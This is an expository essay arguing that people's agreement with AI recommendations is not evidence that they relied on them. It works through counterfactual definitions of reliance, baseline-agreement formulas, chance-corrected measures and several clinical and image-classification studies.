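# Why agreement with AI advice is not evidence of reliance on it

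## What agreement and reliance mean

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system proposes an answer and a person makes the decision. Suppose a doctor looks at an X-ray of a forearm with an obvious fracture. The screen also shows the AI's answer, "fracture", and the doctor writes "fracture". Their agreement tells us very little about the AI's part in the diagnosis, because the doctor would almost certainly have written the same word without seeing the AI's answer. A doctor who barely glanced at the X-ray and copied the AI would have left the same record. This matters because researchers who study how people work with AI often report the share of cases in which people agree with it, and call that share reliance.

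The *AI recommendation* (M) is the answer the AI proposes for a case. The *final decision* (F) is the answer the person gives with the recommendation available. The *unaided answer* (U) is the answer the same person would have given to the same case without the recommendation. For the forearm, M and F are both "fracture", and the hospital's records include both but not U. We feel sure of U only because the break is so plain, and we would not be sure with a hairline crack in a wrist.

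When a person has seen a recommendation, their unaided answer is a counterfactual, meaning what they would have decided without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses standard statistical notation, with D(1) for the decision a person makes on a case with the recommendation and D(0) for the decision the same person makes without it. Each case has both values in principle, but the researcher sees only D(1) if the person got the recommendation and only D(0) if not. Getting a second answer doesn't help much, because a doctor who reads a film alone in the morning has already seen it when reading it with the AI in the afternoon, and a second doctor has a different unaided answer. The same problem arises in online shopping. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) defines the effect of recommending an item as the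 difference between what a customer does with and without the recommendation, and notes that nobody can observe this difference directly.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) lists what a person would decide under each possible recommendation, and with no recommendation. Suppose three doctors read an X-ray. A confident doctor writes "fracture" with or without the AI, whatever it recommends. A wavering doctor writes "fracture" when alone, but drops it if the AI finds nothing. A copying doctor would find nothing alone, and writes "fracture" only if the AI does. When the AI recommends "fracture", all three doctors write "fracture", but only the copying doctor's decision depends on the AI, because the other two would have written the same thing alone.

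Researchers can estimate the average effect of recommendations, though not the effect in a single case, by choosing at random which cases come with one. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash bail or may go free on a signature. A scoring system called the Public Safety Assessment produced a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it in only about half of them. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 75% of the cases where the judge saw it and about 70% of the cases where the judge did not, a difference of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. Treating the 75% agreement rate as a measure of the system's influence on the court would therefore greatly overstate that influence.

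### Two ways to run a study

Most experiments on AI advice use one of two designs. In an *advice-at-once design*, the person sees the recommendation from the start and gives a single answer. In an *answer-first design*, the person answers alone, then sees the recommendation and may revise the answer. *AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) named these designs concurrent and sequential, and the literature uses those terms. The answer-first design comes from older research on advice between people, where it is called the judge-advisor system (the "judge" is the person who decides).

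A trial from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) illustrates the answer-first plan. Participants read a profile of a person, made a prediction with two possible answers, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted to show that they had read it. Finally, they predicted again and rated their confidence again. The researchers could compare the two predictions to see who had changed their answer.

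In an advice-at-once study, participants see the AI's advice along with the problem, so the study records no unaided answer to compare with their final one. Tejeda and colleagues note that agreement could then arise because the person changed their judgment to follow the advice or because they had already reached the same judgment independently. They treat the unaided answer as a hidden quantity and estimate it with a statistical model, which they fit partly on blocks of trials in which the same participants worked without AI.

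*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless bases its analysis on the advice-at-once design, for two reasons. First, many workplaces never ask people for a separate answer before showing them the AI's, so an answer-first experiment studies a routine that few people follow. Second, people who have committed to a first answer may hold on to it, so the experiment may change the behaviour it is meant to measure. For the second reason, a recorded first answer is only a stand-in for the unaided answer, though usually the best one available.

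The answer-first design is nonetheless common in research on appropriate reliance, which roughly means going with the AI when it is right and against it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on the subject. Twenty used an answer-first protocol and four used an advice-at-once protocol, with some using both. The review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these proportions are weak evidence of how common each design is in research on AI advice as a whole.

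### Three meanings of reliance

The word "reliance" has at least three meanings in this literature, and authors slide between them.

In its most common behavioural sense, reliance means *following*, so a person relies on the AI when their final decision matches its recommendation. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) defines reliance as the proportion of AI recommendations that people follow. Schoeffer and colleagues define it as the behaviour of adhering to recommendations or overriding them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes reliance, which concerns whether people act on another party's advice, from trust, which is a willingness to be vulnerable to that party. Proposals to reform the concept still tend to start from whether the person accepted or rejected the recommendation. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023)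 argues that we should judge that choice by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, not by whether the AI happened to be right.

Verbs like "follow", "adhere" and "accept" suggest that the advice influenced the person, but a decision counts as agreement whenever it matches the advice. A doctor who would have diagnosed the broken forearm on the screen anyway counts as having adhered to the AI, just like a colleague who gave up a firm opinion because of its advice.

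In the counterfactual sense, reliance means *dependence*, where the person would have decided differently without the AI's recommendation. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) come close to this definition in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They first describe reliance as a behaviour and therefore directly observable, but then point out that the usual measure is ambiguous, because going with correct advice may reflect good judgment about the advice or "simply an overlap of the human and the AI's decision". They therefore record the person's first answer and count only cases where it differs from the advice. When the first answer, the advice and the final decision are all the same, they say, nobody can objectively measure whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. The match between advice and decision is directly observable, but inferring reliance from it requires a further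 observation.

Later papers make the same distinction. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) rules out inferring reliance when a person's first decision matches the advice, because the person may have acted on their own judgment. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) argue in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that unless researchers measure how people perform before AI assistance, they cannot separate reliance from an outcome that might have happened anyway. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and another ten scored the final decision only against whether the AI was right.

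Reliance can also mean *use*. In this sense, a person relies on a recommendation if it plays a part in reaching the decision, even when the answer stays the same. For example, a doctor who is fairly sure of a fracture would normally order a second image, but skips it because the AI agrees. The diagnosis is the same as it would have been, but the doctor reached it differently. Some researchers try to measure use by asking people about it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured participants' self-reported reliance on the AI separately from their agreement with its advice, and found a correlation of .425 between the two. That leaves over four fifths of the variation in agreement unexplained. The same study also reports negative correlations, between −.17 and −.35, within individual explanation conditions, which are hard to reconcile with the overall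 figure. I would put little weight on the exact number, but it doesn't justify treating the two measures as interchangeable.

The classification that Raees and Papangelis call the dominance view also applies the word "reliance" to unchanged answers. It counts a case as "beneficial reliance" when the first answer, the advice and the final decision are all right. Only two of their 22 studies take this view. Because the label depends only on the pattern of answers, it covers both a doctor who relied on the AI's confirmation and one who ignored it.

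### Why researchers count matches

The first meaning has a practical justification. Recommendations and final decisions are both observable, and many systems already store them. A researcher can compute how often they match without collecting an initial answer, running a comparison group or changing how anyone works. For records from a hospital that introduced its AI years ago, this may be the only measure available.

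For some purposes, the match between decisions and recommendations is the right thing to measure. Suppose an AI is right on two cases out of three, and a person's decisions match its recommendations on two out of three. If they match the two correct recommendations and differ from the wrong one, all three decisions are correct. If they match the wrong recommendation and only one of the correct ones, only one decision is correct. To work out the accuracy of the final decisions, we need to know which recommendations they match, but not why. Schoeffer and colleagues want the concept for this purpose, and their definition suits it. It is a mistake, though, to read a high rate of adherence as a finding about how much the AI influenced people.

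### Reliance where the answers differ

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give a formal definition that takes the person's own answer into account. With U for that answer, the level of reliance is

Pr[F = M | M ≠ U],

the probability that the final decision is the AI's recommendation, given that the recommendation differs from the answer the person reached alone. Suppose a doctor reads 20 films and the AI's recommendation differs from the doctor's own answer on five. If the doctor goes over to the AI on two of those five, the level of reliance is 2/5, or 40%. The other fifteen films don't enter into it. Had the doctor kept the shared answer on all fifteen, a count of matches would have come to 17 out of 20.

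The fifteen are left out because Guo and colleagues treat the decision as a choice between two recommenders, the AI and the person's own earlier judgment. When the two recommend different answers, the final decision shows which one the person went with. When they recommend the same answer, choosing either one produces the same decision, so the researcher can't observe a choice. They conclude that the level of reliance "cannot be defined" there, and they neither set it to zero nor count the case as reliance.

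The definition explicitly assumes that people can form their own prediction about each case and that they consult the AI's recommendation before deciding. Applying it also requires people's judgments without the AI, which a study that shows the advice from the start does not collect. In an example from Guo and colleagues, 200 people each judge 20 defendants alone and then judge the same 20 again with the AI's help.

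Their definition and the counterfactual meaning are closely related but not identical. If U really is what the person would have answered alone, then the decision depended on the recommendation whenever M differs from U and F equals M. Unlike the definition, the counterfactual meaning also applies to the fifteen shared answers, at least in principle. If the doctor would have made the same decision without the AI, the decision did not depend on the AI. The counterfactual meaning also covers an odd case that the formula leaves out, in which the AI agrees with the doctor and the doctor becomes suspicious and changes the answer.

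From here on, reliance means dependence unless a sentence says otherwise. One reason is that following advice already has a name, agreement, and calling it reliance too would leave us without a word for the AI's effect on the decision. The other is that the worries behind this research are mostly about that effect. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer alone but misses it because the AI's advice was wrong. They think it makes a major ethical difference whether the AI led someone into an error or the person would have made it anyway, and that seems right. If the physician would have missed the cancer regardless, taking the AI away would not have saved the patient. People can also use advice without changing their answer, but detecting this takes evidence about how they reach their decisions. Under the counterfactual meaning, a log of recommendations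 and final decisions is not enough to establish that anybody relied on the AI. We also need to know, or estimate, what people would have answered alone.

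## How a high agreement rate arises without influence

The doctor in the earlier example read 20 films, reached the AI's answer independently on 15, and changed to it on two of the other five. A log of recommendations and final decisions would show 17 matches, an agreement rate of 85%, though the AI's advice caused only two of them. The log would show the same 17 matches for a colleague who reached the AI's answer independently on 10 films and changed to it on seven more, or for one who reached it independently on 17 and never changed an answer.

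### Splitting the agreement rate

Baseline agreement (b) is the share of cases in which the unaided answer equals the recommendation. People usually keep an answer that the AI shares, but not always, and the departure rate (d) is the share of these cases in which the final decision no longer matches. What survives of the baseline is therefore b(1 − d). In the remaining cases, a share of 1 − b, the person would have answered differently alone. The conversion rate (r) is the share of those cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation after all, so they contribute (1 − b)r. Adding the two contributions gives the agreement rate:

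A = b(1 − d) + (1 − b)r

For the doctor who switched to the AI's answer on two films, b is 15/20 or 0.75, r is 2/5 or 0.40, and d is zero, so A = 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.85. The formula assumes nothing about how people treat advice, because it only groups the cases by their unaided answers and counts the final matches in each group. But a log supplies only A, which isn't enough to determine b, r and d.

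Suppose for simplicity that nobody ever drops an answer the AI shares, so that d = 0. Very different situations still produce an agreement rate of 85%:

| Baseline agreement (b) | Conversion rate (r) | Agreement rate (A) | Share of agreeing cases that the advice produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.85 | about 6% |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | about 41% |

The last column is (1 − b)r divided by A. With b = 0.80 and r = 0.25, people would have matched the AI in 80 of 100 cases without its advice. They switch to its answer in a quarter of the other 20, which adds five matches, or about 6% of the total of 85. With b = 0.50 and r = 0.70, the advice adds 35 matches, or about 41% of the 85.

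The share of matches that the advice produced does not measure how readily people defer to it. Suppose a doctor would match the AI on 95 of 100 films without its advice, and switches to the AI's answer on the other five. Agreement and the conversion rate are then both 100%, but the advice produced only 5% of the matches because the doctor and the AI seldom disagreed to begin with.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) presents a simple model in which a judge has a default decision for each defendant. When an algorithm recommends a different decision, the judge follows it with some probability, called responsiveness, and otherwise keeps the default. Because the default often matches the recommendation anyway, responsiveness is only a lower bound on how often the judge and the algorithm agree. If they agree in 85% of cases, responsiveness is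 at most 85% and could be zero.

### How often two good readers match

How large should we expect baseline agreement to be? If a person and an AI are both usually right, they will usually give the same answer, because there is only one right answer to give. Write h for the accuracy of the person working alone and m for the accuracy of the AI. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the AI's being wrong on a case makes it neither more nor less likely that the person is wrong on it. They are both right with probability hm and both wrong with probability (1 − h)(1 − m). When a question has only two possible answers, two wrong answers are the same answer, so

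b = hm + (1 − h)(1 − m).

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use this formula to compare people with image-recognition networks, and note that two highly accurate observers necessarily agree on many trials by chance alone. If a person is right 80% of the time and an AI is right 90% of the time, the formula gives 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74, so they would match on about three cases in four even if the person never saw the AI's advice. If both were right 95% of the time, they would match on more than 90% of cases.

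With more than two options, two wrong answers can differ. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, deal with this when comparing language models on multiple-choice questions. They assume that errors fall evenly on all the wrong options. With k options there are k − 1 wrong ones, so a pair of wrong answers coincides with probability 1/(k − 1), and

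b = hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)/(k − 1).

For accuracies of 80% and 90%, this gives a baseline agreement rate of about 0.727 with four options and 0.722 with ten. Extra options hardly lower the baseline because nearly all of the agreement comes from cases where the person and the AI are both right.

These figures are benchmarks, not estimates for any real workplace. People and AI systems often get the same hard cases wrong, which raises the baseline above the formula's value. Calculating the conversion rate from the formula's value would then overstate it. Suppose we observe 85% agreement, assume d = 0 and take b to be 0.74. We would conclude that people switched to the AI's answer in 0.11/0.26, or 42%, of the cases where they would otherwise have differed from it. If they would have matched the AI on 80% of cases without its advice, the correct figure is 25%.

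### Moves toward the AI and moves away from it

Some studies do measure the baseline, for instance by hiding the recommendation in a random half of the cases. It is then tempting to treat A − b as the amount of reliance. Rearranging the formula shows what the difference contains:

A − b = (1 − b)r − bd

The term (1 − b)r is the share of cases in which people switched to the AI's answer. The term bd is the share in which they would have given the AI's answer without the AI but gave a different one after seeing its recommendation. A − b is the first share minus the second, so it can be small either because few people changed their answers or because many changed them in opposite directions. If b = 0.90, r = 0.40 and d = 0.10, people adopt the AI's answer in 4% of all cases and abandon it in 9%. The recommendation changes 13% of the decisions, but agreement falls by only 5 points, from 90% to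 85%.

In the bail experiment by Ben-Michael and colleagues, seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 69.9%. Randomisation makes this a sound estimate of the net change, but calculating the conversion rate, the share of would-be disagreements that became agreements, also requires an assumption about how often the judge moved away from a recommendation. If the judge never did, the conversion rate is about 19%. If the judge did so in 10% of all cases, moves toward the recommendation must make up 15.6% of cases, and the conversion rate is about 52%. A rate of 100% is arithmetically possible, but only if the judge rejected about a third of the recommendations that matched the decision they would have made alone, which is hard to believe.

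*Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes such an assumption. Some of its data come from studies in which one group worked without AI and another with it. For each case, the researchers calculate an acceptance rate by dividing the difference in agreement between the groups by the share of the unaided group that disagreed with the AI, which they treat as the potential for change. In the notation used here, this is (A − b)/(1 − b), which equals r when d = 0. They set the rate to zero if the unaided group already agreed unanimously with the AI, although Guo and colleagues would call reliance undefined in such a case. They also set it to zero if the advised group agreed with the AI less than the unaided group did, because they take this to mean that people rejected the advice.

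Setting negative values to zero can produce a positive acceptance rate from random variation alone. Suppose the advice has no effect on two cases, and 70% of the unaided group agrees with the AI on each. By chance, 74% of the advised group agrees on the first case and 66% on the second. The calculation gives an acceptance rate of 13% for the first and zero for the second, an average of nearly 7%, when the true figure is zero. The bias shrinks as the groups grow, but keeping the negative values would have avoided it.

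### Correcting for chance

Statisticians have long known that two raters can agree by luck, and they have measures that correct for it. The best known is Cohen's kappa. With e for the share of matches we should expect by chance,

κ = (A − e)/(1 − e).

Kappa is 1 when the raters always match and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance. It corrects for chance agreement, but not for all the agreement that would have occurred without the advice.

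*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example with the same 85% agreement as before. Two obstetricians each classify 20 recordings of a fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal, and they match on 17. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. If they had assigned these labels at random in the same proportions, they would have matched on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55, or 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.69. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that pools the two raters' answer frequencies and adjusts for sample size, is also about 0.69. The example involves no advice. If we relabelled one of the obstetricians "AI", both measures would stay the same, and it would be a mistake to report that the other obstetrician had relied on the AI.

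Chance-corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa discount only the agreement expected from guessing. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes Cohen's version as an "always guess" model, in which the raters use each label as often as they really did but assign it at random. Kappa thus discounts the matches we would expect from two people who never looked at the cases. When a doctor and an AI both look at a forearm and answer "fracture", they usually match because the bone is broken. Kappa doesn't discount this kind of agreement, even though it arises without influence.

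Suppose the doctor who is right 80% of the time and the AI that is right 90% of the time read films of which half show a fracture. Each makes errors equally often in both directions, independently of the other. Each then answers "fracture" on half the films, so Cohen's chance agreement is 0.50. Their actual agreement is 0.74, so kappa is 0.24/0.50, or 0.48. The doctor has never seen the AI's answers, so all of that 0.48 comes from their reading the same films.

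*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that kappa equals the probability of copying when one classifier copies another's answer with a fixed probability and otherwise draws an answer at random from the same overall frequencies. Under this model, a doctor who copies the AI on 48% of the films and tosses a coin for the rest has a kappa of 0.48 and an agreement rate of 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.50 = 0.74. The doctor who reads every film carefully and copies nothing has the same kappa and agreement rate. The model works for its intended uses, which are interpreting comparisons between classifiers and planning experiments of adequate size. Applied to a doctor with an AI, it would require that the film has no bearing on the diagnosis whenever the doctor isn't copying, so the theorem doesn't justify using kappa to measure reliance.

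A better correction would account for both parties' accuracy. Goel and colleagues list Cohen's kappa among the measures that do not. Geirhos and colleagues make this adjustment in a measure they call error consistency. It keeps the form of kappa but scores each answer only as right or wrong, and it uses the baseline formula, hm + (1 − h)(1 − m), for e. In the example with 80% and 90% accuracy, e is 0.74, the same as the agreement, so error consistency is correctly zero.

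Error consistency still has two problems as a measure of reliance. First, it requires knowing how accurate people are without the AI, and a study that shows the advice from the start records only how accurate they are with it. Second, it stays above zero when two parties find the same cases difficult, which is what Geirhos and colleagues designed it to detect. In their experiments, people classifying pictures of everyday objects agreed well beyond chance on which ones were easy or hard, a finding about how people see rather than about one person copying another.

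### Agreement before and after advice in four clinical studies

If people also answer before seeing the advice, we no longer have to guess how much agreement shared evidence would produce. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to define the *influence index*, which is how much the chance-corrected agreement between people's answers and the AI's rises from their first answers to their final ones. The agreement can be computed with a measure such as Krippendorff's alpha. For the doctor who never sees the AI's answers, the agreement would be 0.48 both times, so the index would be zero.

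They apply it to four answer-first studies in medicine. They report a total of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, though the samples they describe for the individual studies add up to 314 clinicians.

In the MRI study, 12 radiologists looked for lesions in 120 knee scans. They gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final one. In half the cases, a coloured map marked the regions that mattered for the AI's decision. The AI was simulated, with an accuracy of 80%. The radiologists' first diagnoses were right 79% of the time.

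In the electrocardiogram (ECG) study, 21 medical professionals classified 20 heart tracings three times, first alone, then after seeing a simulated AI's diagnosis, and finally after reading a written explanation. Their first answers were right 56% of the time, and the AI was right 70% of the time. A cardiologist prepared the explanations, 40% of which were deliberately wrong or not quite to the point.

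In the X-ray study, seven orthopaedists judged whether 12 images of the spine showed a fracture. The AI was a real neural network that the researchers had trained on 630 cropped images from a hospital in Milan. Its stated accuracy of 78% presumably comes from a larger test, since no number of correct answers out of 12 gives that percentage. The orthopaedists saw the AI's diagnosis and a map of the image regions that led to it.

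The endoscopy study was by far the largest, with 274 specialists and trainees who each judged up to 90 short video clips of the bowel. They watched a clip, answered, and then watched it again with arrows and circles from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. They gave a yes-or-no answer about lesions for two thirds of the clips and a severity score for the rest.

| Study | Clinicians | Cases | AI accuracy | Final agreement with the AI | Moves to the AI's answer, share of all cases | Influence index |
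|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 12 | 120 | 80% | 71% | 3% | about 0 |
| ECG | 21 | 20 | 70% | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
| X-ray | 7 | 12 | 78% | 72% | 19% | 0.27 |
| Endoscopy | 274 | up to 90 | 80% | 81% | 7% | 0.13 |

Final agreement with the AI was nearly the same in the MRI and X-ray studies, at 71% and 72%. But the orthopaedists switched to the AI's answer in 19% of cases and the radiologists in 3%. The endoscopy study had the highest agreement but the second-lowest index.

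We can use the published figures to calculate how often people agreed with the AI before seeing its advice. Campagner and colleagues also report how often people changed their answer in either direction, which was 24% of cases in the X-ray study and 6% in the MRI study. With two options, every change is either toward the AI's answer or away from it. The orthopaedists therefore moved away in about 5% of cases, and their first answers must have matched the AI's in about 72 − 19 + 5, or 58%. The radiologists moved away in about 3% of cases, as often as they moved toward it, so they agreed with the AI in 71% of cases both before and after the advice. With accuracies of 79% and 80% and independent errors, the radiologists and the AI would already have agreed in 67% of cases.

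Given these baselines, the orthopaedists switched to the AI's answer in roughly 45% of the cases where they had initially disagreed with it, and the radiologists in roughly 10%. About a quarter of the final agreement in the X-ray study came from doctors switching to the AI's answer, against about 4% in the MRI study. Even in the study with the most influence, the doctors had already given the AI's answer in most of the cases that ended in agreement. Campagner and colleagues draw the same conclusion and put the share of such cases at more than two thirds.

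Agreement rose by 14 percentage points, and chance agreement in a balanced two-option task is about one half. Dividing 0.14 by 0.50 gives 0.28, close to the published X-ray index of 0.27. Chance correction therefore mainly changes the scale, while comparison with the first answer separates influence from shared evidence. The index is also a net figure, like A − b, so it could be zero for the radiologists even if some of them moved toward the AI and equally many moved away.

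The overall figures can also hide large differences between groups in a study. In the ECG study, novices agreed with the AI in 82% of cases after they saw its diagnosis, and they had switched to its answer in 25% of cases. Experts agreed in 72% and had switched in 6%. Neither group visibly moved away from the AI at that step, so the novices had started at about 57% agreement, below the experts' 66%. The advice produced about 30% of the novices' final agreement and about 8% of the experts'.

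Some of the published numbers are hard to reconcile. Campagner and colleagues report an overall influence index of zero for the MRI study, with radiologists moving away from the AI's answer in 3% of cases. But when they divide the results by expertise and by whether the AI's answer came with a map, the index is positive in every group, from 0.04 to 0.15, and radiologists move away in at most 1% of cases. In the X-ray study, the overall agreement of 72% is lower than the agreement in each of the three professional groups, which is impossible for an average of those groups. The contrast between the studies doesn't depend on resolving these inconsistencies, since the MRI groups moved to the AI's answer in 3% to 7% of cases and the X-ray groups in 13% to 27%.

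A more serious weakness is that the X-ray study was small. Seven doctors each judged 12 images, making 84 decisions, and they moved to the AI's answer in about 16 of them (19%). The margin of error on that 19% would be about 8 percentage points either way if the decisions were independent, and it should be wider because the same few doctors and images recur. The published intervals deserve little confidence because they are far narrower. For example, the interval for the residents' agreement is 74% to 75%, even though the residents were only some of the seven doctors. The difference from the radiologists' 3% is probably real for these doctors, but seven people are too few to show how orthopaedists in general respond to an AI.

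The other three studies used a simulated AI. An experimenter who sets an AI's accuracy at 80% must also select, deliberately or at random, which cases it gets wrong. That selection affects how often the AI's answers match the clinicians' first answers, and so the baseline. The radiologists' 71% may therefore be a poor guide to how often they would match a real system of the same accuracy.

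## Why people and AI reach the same answer, above all on easy cases

The simplest reason a person and an AI give the same answer is that the evidence is clear, as with the obvious forearm fracture. They may also agree because one answer is right nearly all the time, because the AI learned from people's answers, or because the same feature misleads them both. Each of these can raise baseline agreement without any influence from the advice.

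### What makes the answers coincide

When the evidence is clear, people can give the same answer as an AI without seeing it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked participants whether two photographs showed the same man. In one condition, participants saw the AI's prediction only if they pressed a key. "AI agreement" was the percentage of responses that matched the prediction, whether or not the participant had revealed it. Because the AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs, an accurate participant who never pressed the key would still have a high agreement rate.

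Clear evidence leads people to agree with the AI only if the AI gets the easy case right. As an attention check, Kokje and colleagues included pairs of photographs that showed a man and a woman, with an AI prediction of "match". Anyone who looked at them should have disagreed with the AI. The researchers excluded participants who failed two or more of these checks.

Skewed base rates also produce agreement. Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 people and ten of them have a tumour. A doctor working alone finds five of the tumours, the AI finds all ten, and neither raises a false alarm. They agree on 995 scans, or 99.5%, mostly because both call the normal scans normal. If the doctor then adopts the AI's answer on the other five, agreement rises by only half a percentage point, although the doctor now finds twice as many tumours. Cohen's kappa shows the change more clearly, rising from 0.66 to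 1, but it was already 0.66 before the doctor saw the AI's advice.

A diagnostic AI may also have learned from images that doctors labelled. If those doctors habitually called a certain faint shadow "pneumonia", the AI will tend to do the same. A doctor with similar training would make the same diagnosis without the AI's advice. The two answers match because doctors' labels influenced the AI long before this patient's scan, and they match whether or not the patient has pneumonia.

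Misleading features can also lead people and AI to the same wrong answer, even without shared training. In a child's X-ray, a growth plate looks like a dark line across the bone, and both a doctor and an AI might mistake it for a fracture. Such features matter even more when a question has many possible answers. If there are ten options and errors are spread evenly across the nine wrong ones, two wrong answers match only one time in nine. If one wrong option is especially tempting, they may match most of the time.

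Shared errors like these push baseline agreement above what the formula for independent errors gives. For a person who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time, the formula gave 74%. If the person is also wrong on every case the AI gets wrong, both are wrong on 10% of cases and right on 80%, so they agree on 90%.

### Mixing easy and hard cases

The formula can also set the baseline too low when cases differ in difficulty, even if errors are independent within the easy cases and within the hard ones. Suppose each case has two possible answers, and 70% of a doctor's cases are easy. The doctor and the AI are each right on 98% of the easy cases. On the other 30%, which are hard, the doctor alone is right 60% of the time and the AI 70%.

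| Cases | Share of all cases | Doctor's accuracy alone | AI's accuracy | Baseline agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Hard | 30% | 60% | 70% | 54% |
| All | 100% | 86.6% | 89.6% | 83% |

On easy cases, baseline agreement is 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02, or 96%. On hard cases, it is 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30, or 54%. Weighting these by the number of cases gives 83%. Using only the average accuracies gives 0.866 × 0.896 + 0.134 × 0.104, or 79%, which is about four percentage points too low.

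To see where the missing points come from, write h for the doctor's accuracy and m for the AI's. Within each group, baseline agreement is 1 − h − m + 2hm. Averaging h and m separately is harmless for the terms −h and −m, but not for the product hm. Because both parties do better on easy cases, the average of the product is larger than the product of the averages. The difference is the covariance of the two accuracies, and it enters the formula twice:

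2 × 0.70 × 0.30 × (0.98 − 0.60) × (0.98 − 0.70) = 0.045

If the AI were equally accurate on easy and hard cases, the last bracket would be zero and the average accuracies would give the right answer. If the AI did better on cases doctors find hard, the correction would be negative. So an AI whose strengths differ from a doctor's agrees with the doctor less often at baseline than an equally accurate AI with similar strengths.

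### High agreement without reliance

Now suppose the doctor sees the AI's recommendations. On easy cases, the advice changes no answers. On hard cases, it converts half of the would-be disagreements, and the doctor never abandons an answer that the AI shares. Out of 1,000 cases, we would expect roughly these numbers:

| Cases | Matches without advice | Matches the advice adds | Final agreement | Conversion rate |
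|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 easy | 673 | 0 | 96% | 0% |
| 300 hard | 162 | 69 | 77% | 50% |
| All 1,000 | 835 | 69 | 90% | 42% |

The doctor agrees with the AI more often on the easy cases, where the doctor does not rely on it at all, than on the hard cases, where its advice changes 23% of the decisions. Someone who treated agreement as reliance would wrongly conclude that the doctor relies on the AI more on the easy cases.

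The overall figure of 90% is just as hard to interpret, because the advice produced only 69 of the 904 matches, or about 8%. A researcher who used the 79% baseline from the average accuracies would estimate that the advice converted about 54% of the disagreements into matches. The correct figure is 42%, because the doctor and the AI would have disagreed on only 165 cases without the advice, not 210.

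A doctor who ignores the AI would still agree with it on 96% of easy cases and 54% of hard ones, while a doctor who always copies it would agree on 100% of both. Their agreement rates would therefore differ by only 4 percentage points on easy cases, but by 46 on hard ones.

### Sorting noisy pictures with and without AI

Researchers can test the effect of difficulty by making the evidence less clear and including trials without AI. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) asked 132 people to sort pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. They used 256 pictures, two from each category at each of eight levels of phase noise, including zero. Phase noise shifts the wave patterns that make up an image out of alignment.

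Participants classified 48 pictures with AI and then 16 without, and did this four times. The AI was an image-recognition network that assigned each category a probability, shown as darker shading for more probable categories. The researchers trained three versions for different lengths of time, so that one was less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Each participant used only one version and saw the correct answer after every picture.

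People were more accurate with each version of the AI than without it, even with the version that was less accurate than they were. This gain is good evidence that the AI changed some answers. But the study measured accuracy, not agreement or switching, and average accuracy doesn't show how many answers changed, because switches to correct answers and switches to wrong ones cancel out.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues also tested for automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on machine recommendations, by comparing participants' accuracy with that of someone who always chose the AI's answer. Participants using the weakest AI were more accurate than someone who always copied it, so they cannot have copied it every time. When participants were highly confident, though, always copying would have given about the same accuracy as they achieved. We should expect this on easy pictures, because a person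 who copies the AI and one who ignores it will both usually be right. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about whether people copied the AI on pictures they felt sure of.

In a related paper, Tejeda and colleagues, from the same research group, measured how difficulty affected performance in 60 participants who followed this plan and another 75 who answered before seeing the AI's advice. Accuracy was nearly perfect on undistorted pictures and close to chance (1 in 16, or about 6%) at the highest noise level. The AI helped most at intermediate levels, because clear pictures left almost no room for improvement and the AI presumably struggled too at the highest noise level. In the group that saw the advice from the start, average accuracy with AI was 57%, 62% and 68% for the three versions of the AI, from weakest to strongest. In the answer-first group, it was 56%, 61% and 65%.

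We can roughly estimate from these accuracies how often the person and the AI would agree without advice. If both recognise nearly every undistorted picture, they will agree on nearly every one. Someone who guesses evenly among 16 categories will match the AI about 6% of the time, however accurate the AI is. Real guesses are not perfectly even, but agreement without advice must still fall steeply as the noise increases. An agreement rate for the whole set would therefore depend heavily on how many clear pictures the researchers included.

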